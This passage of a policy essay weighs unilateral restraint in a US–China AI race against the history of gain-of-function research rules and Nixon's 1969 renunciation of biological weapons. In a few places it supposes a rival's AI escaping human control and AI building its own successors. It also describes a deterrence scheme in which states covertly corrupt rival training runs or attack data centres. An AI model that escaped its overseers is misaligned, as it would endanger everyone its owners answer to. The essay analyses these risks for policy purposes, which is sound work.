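People who think a lead in AI is valuable but not decisive can avoid much of this. They have less reason to expect a rival to risk war over it, or to expect AI to grow too fast to control. But they have to give up the claim that a brief slowdown could make a country lose its independence. Katzke and Futerman object to a race to superintelligence, but not to the wider aim of staying ahead of China in technology.

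People who accept the assumptions have a better reply. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that a race would be terrible, but a country also needs to know what would happen if it held back and its rival did not. It would then face the risk that the rival would lose control of its AI, and the risk of domination if the rival kept control. The domestic danger might also be greater in an authoritarian rival, where the government starts with fewer checks on its power. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries should cooperate and verify, which the strategic-advantage argument does not rule out. Their argument is a strong objection to a government refusing to seek an agreement because it expects to win.

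*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the risk of attack as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They claim that if one country sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, and attack the data centres if that failed. If every country expected this, none could gain much by trying. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

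If they are right, a lead is less valuable than premise 4 assumes, because rivals would not let anyone use it to become dominant. The threat of sabotage would also protect a country that had held back, as long as it could still carry out the sabotage. That might require good AI, since the success of an attack on a well-defended project depends partly on which side has better hacking tools. A country could therefore be somewhat behind and still be protected, but not if it gave up the technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to remain competitive.

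*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a reply by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI. Abecassis asks what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its project, so each country must know how close the other is and what would provoke an attack. If AI is improving itself inside a company, outsiders may not notice in time. Destroying a data centre may also only delay a project if its owners have copied the model elsewhere.

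The other problem is that a government could overestimate its rival's progress, attack an ordinary commercial project and start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into war. The incident channel might reduce this danger, but only if the two governments first agree on what it is for. Deterrence through sabotage would also require much of the same information as an agreement, because in both cases each country has to know what the other is building.

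## Whether pathogen research was defended in the same way

Fear of a rival has made governments and companies unwilling to slow frontier AI alone. The United States has been more willing to limit gain-of-function research. In 2014 it stopped paying for some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and in 2026 it banned federal funding for a wider range of them, each time without any assurance that other countries would do the same. Many scientists defended the research, but mostly by claiming benefits that people in every country could share.

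### What the experiments were supposed to achieve

The dispute began in late 2011 with two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among humans.

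*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviews the benefits defenders expected from this work. They expected it to show whether H5N1 could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Health officials could then watch for the dangerous mutations in nature, and manufacturers could start on vaccines before an outbreak.

Critics doubted that the research would improve surveillance much. A natural pandemic strain might have different mutations from the laboratory strains, and Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani thought international surveillance was too weak to find it in time. Selgelid had argued earlier that even a prompt warning might not help much, because health authorities could do little to contain swine flu once it had emerged. He also doubted that the research would help with vaccines, since companies were unlikely to develop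 and stockpile a vaccine against a strain that had not yet appeared in nature.

The gain in understanding is harder to dismiss. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues argued that only an experiment like this could show with certainty that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and that this knowledge might be useful in unpredictable ways. Lipsitch and Galvani objected that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and that one mutation can have different effects in different strains. Michael Imperiale and Casadevall replied that anyone who doubts the benefits because ferrets are not humans should doubt the risks for the same reason. That is fair, but it is a reason to lower estimates of both the benefits and the risks, and it doesn't show which are larger.

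Lipsitch also argued that if safer research could answer many of the same questions, a reviewer should credit a dangerous experiment only with what it adds. In the earlier test for holding back, *b* is the ordinary benefit that a country gives up. On his view, *b* for these experiments is far smaller than the value of flu research as a whole.

Francis Collins, then NIH's director, defended the research on similar grounds to Fouchier's supporters, citing benefits that don't depend on one country being ahead of others. In 2014 he said it helped scientists assess which new pathogens could cause a pandemic and helped officials prepare, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2017 he stressed its value for developing countermeasures against fast-evolving pathogens, as Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research* reports.

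### Weighing lives against lives

NIH also hired Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, to assess the risks and benefits. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked on the assessment, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that NIH wanted to know the absolute risk of an accident, but too many data were missing, so Gryphon could only compare the risks of different experiments. Human error mattered most. In their model of one kind of leak, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories and had to take most of their error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

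Other estimates of the risk differed widely. Selgelid cites one by Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year a laboratory did such work. Fouchier calculated that his own precautions reduced the risk to one pandemic in 33 billion years.

The benefits were even harder to measure. Rocco Casagrande told the government's biosecurity advisory board in 2015 that Gryphon lacked the data to quantify them and would describe them instead. The board had asked Gryphon to consider scientific knowledge, surveillance, medical countermeasures, better policy decisions and economic gains, and how each affected security. Its list did not include being ahead of another country.

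Selgelid uses invented numbers to show how a full comparison might work. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that H5N1 evolves into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, an expected loss of 10 million lives. With the research, there is a 50% chance that new control measures limit the deaths in such a pandemic to 40 million, so the expected loss falls to 7 million. But accidents and misuse add a 1.1% chance of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory and, in the worst case, kills 2.5 billion people, which adds 2.66 million expected deaths. On average the research saves 340,000 lives, but it also creates a small chance of a disaster 25 times as bad as the natural one. Selgelid thinks people could reasonably refuse that gamble, and that policy should reflect how much risk the public is willing to take.

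In this example, as in AI, holding back leaves a danger in place. But the danger here comes from natural evolution, which does not speed up in response to laboratory work, so the research cannot provoke a race with it.

Selgelid counts deaths wherever they occur. Under his framework, an experiment is more acceptable if other countries accept it, if wealthy countries share the benefits widely, and if they compensate anyone who is harmed. A benefit that stayed in one country would therefore count against the experiment, whereas in the strategic-advantage argument it is a reason to go ahead.

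People in the debate often cited foreign laboratories as a reason for restraint. Several scientists feared that as more groups did and published this work, laboratories in countries with weaker safety rules would copy it. If so, an American experiment would increase the risk abroad as well as at home, and an American decision to stop could reduce both.

### The pause of 2014 and its waiver

Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that 39 H5N1 researchers agreed among themselves in January 2012 to pause experiments that made the virus more transmissible in mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. Pausing by agreement was fairly easy because so few laboratories did this work.

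National security mattered in that dispute mainly because someone might misuse the results. The advisory board first recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details that would help an attacker. In March 2012 it voted unanimously to recommend publishing a revised version of one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other.

The government began its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 in federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein points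 out that the word "urgently" ruled out necessary research that could wait for a new policy.

*NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported in December 2014, about two months into the pause, that some projects could already restart. By the time the pause ended in December 2017, NIH had used the waiver to exempt ten of the 21 projects it had stopped, five on flu and five on MERS, according to Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a copy of a New York Times article. NIH is a health agency and both diseases were infecting people at the time, so it probably granted most exemptions on public health grounds. Even an exemption for national security would not have had to rest on competition with other countries, since a government can want protection from an outbreak or an attack without wanting to be ahead of anyone.

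### An argument about adversaries

Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, come much closer to the strategic-advantage argument. Both work at the National Defense University in Washington, and they wrote after the Trump administration had proposed a pause on all domestic gain-of-function research. They argue that American rules do not bind other countries, so foreign laboratories could continue during a pause, and the pause might even give competitors, adversaries and terrorists opportunities to advance harmful uses of the research. They add that some groups might claim to be doing medical research while developing something that could serve as a weapon.

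Giordano and DiEuliis also think the research is worth doing. It can show how viruses jump from animals to people or become resistant to drugs, and so help health agencies prepare tests and treatments before an outbreak. They contrast this preparation with the delays in developing tests and vaccines early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They call an outright ban a reactionary stance that would hold back science.

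But they do not conclude that American scientists should work without restrictions to keep up. They think a precursor of the COVID-19 virus very likely escaped by accident from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which they believe had poor safety standards. (Other scientists think the evidence points to an animal origin.) They would allow gain-of-function research only where no safer method could answer an important question. Work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic would take place in high-security laboratories. A global body, perhaps under the World Health Organization, would oversee it, and researchers would record their results in an international registry.

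So Giordano and DiEuliis accept something like premise 3, that rivals would carry on, and they fear what those rivals might do. But they do not claim that the United States would gain power by making more dangerous viruses than China, so their argument lacks the kind of strategic stake found in AI. Nor do they explain how an American pause would help an adversary. Perhaps American scientists would know less about what an adversary could make and would be slower to prepare a defence. That would be a real disadvantage, though its size would depend on how much the scientists could learn by safer methods.

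Like the pause they criticise, the strict American safety rules that Giordano and DiEuliis propose would not bind foreign laboratories. A global body could inspect only the countries that admitted it. Adversaries would also learn from the registry what American scientists had discovered, although Giordano and DiEuliis warn that open publication lets adversaries exploit such findings. The advantage of strict rules over a ban is that they preserve more of the research. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for the research's medical value than for any need to keep up with rivals.

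### The ban of July 2026

The Trump administration chose a ban. The executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which Trump signed in May, directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July. It states that in some clear cases the potential benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "domestically or abroad in any circumstance."

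The ban applies to federally funded research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening people's immunity to it or the vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
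- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Earlier rules applied to a list of pathogens or to those that might cause a pandemic, but the new ones cover any biological agent. If a project might produce one of these results, an independent board must first review it to make sure it does not fall under the ban.

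The policy has no exemption for national security. If a borderline project is "critical to national security" and its potential benefits exceed its risks, the head of an agency may ask the board to review it within 30 days instead of the usual 90. This speeds up the review but does not lift the ban, whereas the 2014 waiver let agencies fund research that the pause would otherwise have stopped. The policy still allows the development of essential medical countermeasures, and under a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to them against its possible harm. A sympathetic reviewer might therefore approve some useful experiments by deciding that they were not dangerous enough to fall under the ban.

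The rules for foreign work are stricter in some ways. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, such as China, even if the experiment is harmless. In other countries with inadequate oversight, they must assess the risk and the institution's ability to manage it before funding research that could pose a threat. HHS, the US health department, urged international partners to join in ending dangerous gain-of-function research, but the American ban does not depend on their agreement, so it is unilateral restraint, at least for government-funded research.

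Officials considered China when they wrote these rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, a fact sheet on the 2025 order, said that a laboratory accident had probably caused COVID-19, and blamed the previous administration for funding research in China. Trump's administration treated a suspected Chinese accident as a reason to stop, at home as well as abroad, whereas he treats Chinese competition in AI as a reason to keep going.

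The ban has a large gap because it does not cover privately funded research. Research institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report any dangerous gain-of-function research they do with other funds, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules. But the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

Many scientists objected. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, said that the broad definitions would hinder research the country needs for future outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that investing in safer facilities and training would be better than prohibiting research. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out to be anything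 from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The 40 projects that agencies had suspended in 2025 stayed suspended while officials worked out the details. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

ASM's objection is about national preparedness, but does not depend on there being a rival. If American research leads to a better flu vaccine, Americans are safer whether or not anyone in China receives it. In the terms of the test, ASM argues that *b* is larger than the government thinks. To object on strategic grounds, it would also have to argue that *s*, the value of leading a rival, is large.

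### Why leadership did not prevent the ban

The government restricted this research while promising to keep America ahead in biology. The 2025 fact sheet has a heading about "promoting American biotechnology dominance", and the 2026 policy opens with the statement that life sciences research is necessary for global leadership in biotechnology. The two aims are compatible if that leadership comes from biotechnology as a whole. Companies can develop medicines, crops and vaccines without making a virus more transmissible, so the United States could give up a few dozen projects and keep almost all of its lead.

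Countries have little strategic advantage to gain from enhanced pathogens themselves for other reasons too. Scientists usually publish their results, and the rules that the US health department adopted in 2013 for experiments making H5N1 more transmissible even required that researchers expect to share the results broadly. Countries can also share vaccines. An enhanced virus is a poor weapon because nobody can control where it goes once it spreads between people, and it can return to the country that released it.

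The added risk, *p*₁ − *p*₀, also changes if few others would run the same experiment. When the United States pays for much of a field, withdrawing its money removes some of the danger instead of moving it abroad. According to Epstein, HHS had funded both H5N1 projects that started the dispute, including the Dutch one. If the White House is right that American money also supported dangerous research in China, ending that funding should reduce *p*₀ as well. This evidence is modest, though, because China can pay for its own experiments.

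Even if China carried on, the case for stopping would remain fairly strong, because each laboratory can have its own accident. Suppose a catastrophe again counts as a loss of 1000 and an American laboratory has a 1% chance of causing one. Safer methods would provide most of the same knowledge, so *b* is only 3. If nobody else does the experiments, stopping them avoids an expected loss of 10. If a Chinese laboratory also does them, with the same risk, the chance of at least one accident is 1.99%, and stopping the American work still avoids an expected loss of 9.9. The stake would have to be about 7 to justify continuing. These numbers are invented and leave out natural outbreaks. As with AI, the case for holding back is weaker for misuse, because an attacker could use a recipe that a foreign team had published.

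### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One can argue that pathogen research and AI differ only in the size of these quantities. The stake in pathogen research is above zero, since a country that understood an enhanced virus first could vaccinate its own people before anyone else. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, expected the benefits to go disproportionately to wealthier countries. Officials also mentioned national security in both the 2014 waiver and the 2026 provision for faster reviews, so they evidently thought it might sometimes matter.

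AI shares some features that made restraint easier in biology. Its medical benefits can cross borders, and rivals have sometimes copied new methods within months. An AI system that escaped human control would be no easier to direct at a chosen target than a virus. Each country's project could also fail in its own way.

The best reply is that the dangerous part of AI is harder to separate from the valuable part. Hardly anyone thinks America leads in biotechnology because it makes viruses more transmissible, but many people think it leads in AI because it trains the most powerful models. Giving up the dangerous experiments would do little to weaken American leadership in biology, but might weaken it a great deal in AI. But this difference is also one of degree. A limit on AI systems that build their own successors, for example, would leave companies free to sell and improve many other products.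 How much it would reduce the American lead depends on how much of that lead comes from automated research.

The two policies also differ less than they appear to. In biology the government mostly decided what to fund, and Selgelid notes that refusing to fund research interferes with scientists less than censoring it does. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so slowing it would require something closer to the new law the government still needs for privately funded pathogen research. The administration's willingness to end its own grants is therefore weak evidence that it would forbid companies from doing profitable work, even in biology.

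The 2026 policy also covers work that combines the two technologies. Scientists may use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, as long as no foreign entity of concern takes part, but the ban can apply once they plan to make one. The White House will only monitor how AI and biology combine, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This fits the idea that the government is more cautious about restricting AI, especially since its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, prioritises biotechnology. Treating designing and making an agent differently also makes sense for ordinary safety reasons, because a design on a computer cannot accidentally infect anyone. But someone could steal a design and use it, and the month before the policy, Altman and Amodei had joined a public warning that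 AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain.

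## When a state gave up biological weapons alone

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The American weapons programme existed to fight or deter an enemy, whereas the civilian scientists who later made flu viruses more transmissible hoped to gain medical knowledge. Nixon's decision is therefore the closest case in biology of a state holding back alone despite a strategic argument for continuing.

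### Why Nixon gave them up

Nixon's main reason was that the weapons did not seem very useful. In October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council wrote that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, and retaliating with them would take too long. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, thought that two weeks might pass before an attack made people ill, and two more before the United States could strike back. The staff thought germs that only disabled people might help in a surprise attack on a poorly defended country, but not in retaliation. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave similar advice to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

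The staff may have underrated the weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. But commanders can have no good occasion to use a weapon even if it works well in tests.

The United States also had nuclear weapons, which most of Nixon's advisers thought would deter a large biological attack. The staff added that biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

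Biological weapons were cheap, too, and almost any industrial country could make them. If they became an accepted part of war, poorer countries could threaten American cities without paying for a nuclear bomb. An American arsenal would have been a sign to those countries that biological weapons were worth having, and would have made it harder for the United States to object. This conclusion follows from what the staff wrote about cost and availability, though their summary does not draw it.

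Finally, Nixon expected to gain diplomatically and at home. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and the United States could support it only by giving up its own weapons. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the American programme. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved this. In public, Nixon stressed that biological weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics.

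### The objections inside the government

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the only advisers who wanted to keep the weapons. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the 18 November meeting at which their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, made the case. He said the weapons' main value was deterrence and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. Answering with nuclear weapons would risk escalation. The programme cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and nobody could easily verify what the enemy had. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days but, if closed, would need two to three years to reopen.

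Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, replied that biological weapons had no deterrent value, and DuBridge doubted that they were much use for retaliation. Nixon's advisers proposed to guard against surprises by continuing defensive research, with only enough offensive work to learn what an enemy might do. The intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries.

Nobody solved the problem of verification. The director of central intelligence, Richard Helms, had planned to open the meeting by admitting that his agencies knew very little about Soviet abilities and intentions. But if American biological weapons added nothing to deterrence, that was true whatever the size of the Soviet stockpile, so the lack of intelligence mattered less. Wheeler eventually said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and wanted a minimal defensive programme.

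Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, including some in West Germany, though he promised not to use them first. Chemical weapons act quickly enough to affect a battle, and officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in them in Europe. Some argued that nuclear weapons made chemical ones unnecessary too, but they did not persuade him. He judged both chemical and biological weapons by the advantage they gave the country, and in the same week that he decided to keep the first, he gave up the second because he had concluded that they offered very little. His decision to give up biological weapons is therefore a weak precedent for giving up a technology that a government believes to be powerful.

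### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Nixon's decision spurred negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the arms-control researcher Jonathan Tucker in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004). Countries began signing the convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. But the convention did not provide for inspections. Nixon's advisers had noticed the same gap in the British draft, which relied on complaints being investigated through the United Nations.

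The Soviet Union joined the convention and broke it for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons while pretending to do civilian research. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Moscow decided to build up this programme at about the time Nixon ended the American one. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering, then new, to try to make germs more useful in war than natural ones. They made some that resisted antibiotics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, which rates the programme far above any other known. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a site in Sverdlovsk, in the deadliest accident of any Cold War biological weapons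 programme.

One reading of this history is that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint. Nixon had promised that the intelligence agencies would be watching, so an enemy who ignored the new limits could not surprise the United States. But the West learned the full size of the Soviet programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In a war, Americans might have faced diseases that their doctors could not treat. The danger continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, because thousands of weapons scientists were left short of work and had knowledge that other governments or terrorists might have paid for.

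The other reading is that the United States lost little, because Soviet germ weapons gave Moscow no usable advantage. A secret weapon cannot deter or intimidate anyone. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and American germ weapons would not have helped treat people infected in one. To show that restraint harmed the United States, a critic would have to say what an American germ arsenal would have prevented. It had not prevented the Soviet programme, which began decades before 1969 and continued while the United States had germ weapons of its own.

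It is also unclear whether Moscow believed there was any American restraint to exploit. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former senior Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme and found that officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The United States had encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s it ran a secret disinformation campaign implying that it had a hidden biological weapons programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The CIA also kept a small stock of anthrax and other agents in violation of Nixon's order. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975. The revelation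 may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, but it cannot explain a build-up that had already started.

The second reading is more convincing about what the United States lost, although no war ever tested it. The first reading is right that an unverified promise did not bind the Soviet Union. The case provides less evidence about how a rival would respond to restraint that it could see and believe.

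### Making a weapon in order to study it

*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council order that carried out Nixon's decision, limited American work to defence. But it still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where this was necessary to decide what defences the country needed. People could therefore still argue that an enemy will do the work if we do not, but now as a reason for defensive research. If an enemy might create a new pathogen, a defender has a reason to create it first and look for a treatment. Officials call such work threat assessment or threat characterization.

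In 1975 the White House allowed studies of the country's vulnerabilities, but did not authorise anyone to create new pathogens or ways of turning them into weapons. Tucker writes that in the late 1990s the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies secretly went beyond these limits without telling Congress. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three of their projects:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.
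- A CIA contractor rebuilt and tested a small Soviet-designed germ bomb to see how well it spread its contents.
- A Pentagon agency built a mock weapons factory to learn whether someone could mass-produce anthrax with ordinary commercial equipment.

The George W. Bush administration said that all three complied with the convention because their purpose was defensive. Some legal scholars disagreed about the bomb, arguing that the convention allows countries to keep germs for peaceful purposes but bans the equipment for delivering them whatever the purpose.

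Such work became more prominent after the terrorist attacks of 2001. The Department of Homeland Security founded a centre for it at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Penrose Albright, a senior official there, said the government had to think through how someone might genetically modify germs "so we can get ahead of the emerging threat". Petro and Carus (2005) give a more practical defence in *Biological threat characterization research*. Intelligence about biological weapons is often unclear or late, and advances in biology lengthen the list of possible dangers. A government can't prepare for all of them, so it needs experiments to find out which are real before spending money on vaccines and drugs.

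Tucker objects that people who invent threats in a laboratory tend to assume that an enemy would solve a problem as they would, so they may prepare for a weapon that nobody else would have built. He also thinks the work could provoke the danger it is meant to prevent, because defensive and offensive research look much alike and rivals that hear of the American experiments may start their own. A trusted scientist could also steal a new pathogen in a small vial. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* similarly concludes that threat-assessment projects make attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

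The two sides partly agree. Gerald Parker, who directed the department's threat-analysis office, said that his scientists would not make pathogens more harmful just to see what might happen, but might test such a pathogen if reliable information suggested that someone else had already made it. Tucker would allow that too, in rare cases and with the president's approval. But he cites a 2004 briefing in which the centre's deputy director listed genetic engineering of pathogens among its planned subjects. Outsiders could not easily tell which description was accurate.

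Secrecy made Parker's assurance hard to check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), the government expected about 120 people to work at the Fort Detrick laboratory, more than 95% of them with top-secret clearance. The department itself decided whether their experiments complied with the convention, and critics wanted other agencies to take part. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) attributes the controversy partly to the public's limited knowledge of how officials choose and carry out this research. It is easy to claim that enemies are about to build something when the evidence for and against the claim is classified.

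Threat research also made it harder for states to agree on restraint. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan, six years in negotiation, to add declarations and inspections to the convention, partly because visits to American laboratories might expose secret threat research. The administration also doubted that inspections would catch cheaters and wanted to protect companies' secrets, so it might have rejected the plan anyway. The United States did this research because it feared what rivals were hiding, and inspections might have revealed some of that.

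Tucker recommended another act of unilateral restraint. The president would publicly give up making more dangerous pathogens to study threats that nobody had yet produced, and would urge other countries to do the same. Scientists would instead work on drugs that act against many germs, and on developing treatments within weeks of finding a new germ. As in 1969, the argument that the country would lose little through restraint depended on a belief that the work added little to its defences.

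### When a country can afford to hold back

Nixon gave up little by the earlier test, which compares what a country gives up with the added risk it avoids. He lost almost no ordinary benefit, *b*, because work on vaccines could continue. The strategic stake, *s*, was small because biological weapons gave the country little power, another weapon already deterred the enemy, and the country could bear the loss if the enemy cheated.

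Biological weapons can be much less useful to a country that already has another deterrent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biological attack would do 500 units of damage to a country, and that having its own biological weapons would halve the chance of an attack from 2% to 1%. The weapons would then reduce expected damage by 5 units. If nuclear weapons had already reduced the chance to 0.1%, halving it again would reduce expected damage by only 0.25 units. That is 20 times less, even though an attack would be just as deadly.

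The two sides disagree most about how much power frontier AI gives its owner. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think a lead at the frontier is worth an enormous amount, while Ding, Arbel and Tokson think it is worth much less. Even if it is worth less, restraint would mean giving up more than it did in 1969, because better models also have ordinary uses that germ weapons lacked. Military leaders also want the technology. Laird was ready to give up germ weapons, whereas Hegseth is pressing his forces to adopt AI faster.

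Nuclear weapons are again the obvious substitute for a country that holds back on frontier AI. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI is unlikely to disable them, and if so, they would still protect the country. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could disable them, in which case they would fail when the country most needed them. Even a secure nuclear arsenal would do little against lost markets or everyday hacking, because few rivals would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for those. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to deter rivals with sabotage might fill part of this gap, but only for a country that stayed fairly close to the frontier.

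AI probably differs most from germ weapons in the consequences of cheating. The United States could tolerate a Soviet violation that lasted nearly two decades because it did not steadily increase Soviet power. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, a country that cheated could pull further ahead every month, and even one undetected year would be longer than the American lead in 2026. Rivals might catch up more slowly than DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model, because a secret project would give them less to learn from. However, the project would also have no customers to help pay for its chips.

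These conditions may hold for one use of AI and not for another. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical and nuclear ones. A government could likewise forbid models that help people design pathogens, and it would lose little power even if a rival allowed them. Limits on AI that builds its own successors would be much harder to accept, because the people who fear a Chinese lead expect most of that lead to come from such AI.

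## Who has to prove what in pathogen research and in AI

Nixon made the decision to give up germ weapons himself. His advisers had to persuade him, but he did not have to prove to anyone that the country would be safe without them. Decisions about dangerous research usually involve more people, such as a scientist who applies, a reviewer who objects and an agency or court that chooses. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce evidence and persuade. If that party fails, the other side's position stands. A new AI model whose safety nobody can establish stays off the market if its developer has to prove that it is safe, but goes on sale if a regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

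### Four questions

A rule can divide the burden in several ways, so it helps to ask four questions about each one:

1. What is the default, meaning what happens if nobody proves anything?
2. Who must produce the evidence?
3. How strong must the evidence be?
4. Who decides whether it is strong enough?

The answers do not always favour the same side. A law can make a company produce all the evidence, by testing its model and publishing the results, but still allow release by default, whatever the results are.

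The default also matters because proof takes time. Suppose a court needs three months to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A developer that has to withhold the model during the case could win and still lose a 90-day lead over its rivals. If the developer can sell the model in the meantime, anyone could use it for three months, even if the government eventually wins.

### Permission to do dangerous biology

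American rules on gain-of-function research require scientists to justify risky experiments before the government funds them. When the government ended its funding pause in December 2017, HHS adopted a framework for experiments likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. These projects had to pass a special review and meet eight conditions before receiving HHS money. The two most demanding were that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question more safely. Reviewers also had to be satisfied that the science was sound, the laboratory could work safely and the research was ethical.

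An applicant who could not persuade the reviewers got no money. But the burden of proof fell only on scientists whose projects had been referred for review. If the funding agency did not expect an experiment to produce an enhanced pathogen, it could treat the application like any other. HHS reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years.

The US government published a broader policy in May 2024. It covered more pathogens and required scientists to check their own proposals against its definitions. A committee at their institution would review their answers, and the most dangerous projects would still need a federal review with similar tests. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

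The 2026 policy, which bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, changes what a scientist has to show. Under the 2017 framework, an applicant could admit that an experiment was dangerous and argue that it was worth the danger. Now the applicant has to show that the experiment does not fall under the ban. The U.S. Government sets out who vouches for what:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
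2. If it might be, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. They also write a plan to keep the project from becoming the banned kind.
3. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.
4. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and looks for risky projects that the institution missed.
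5. A single independent board for the whole government reviews the borderline projects and makes a recommendation.
6. The agency decides whether to fund them.

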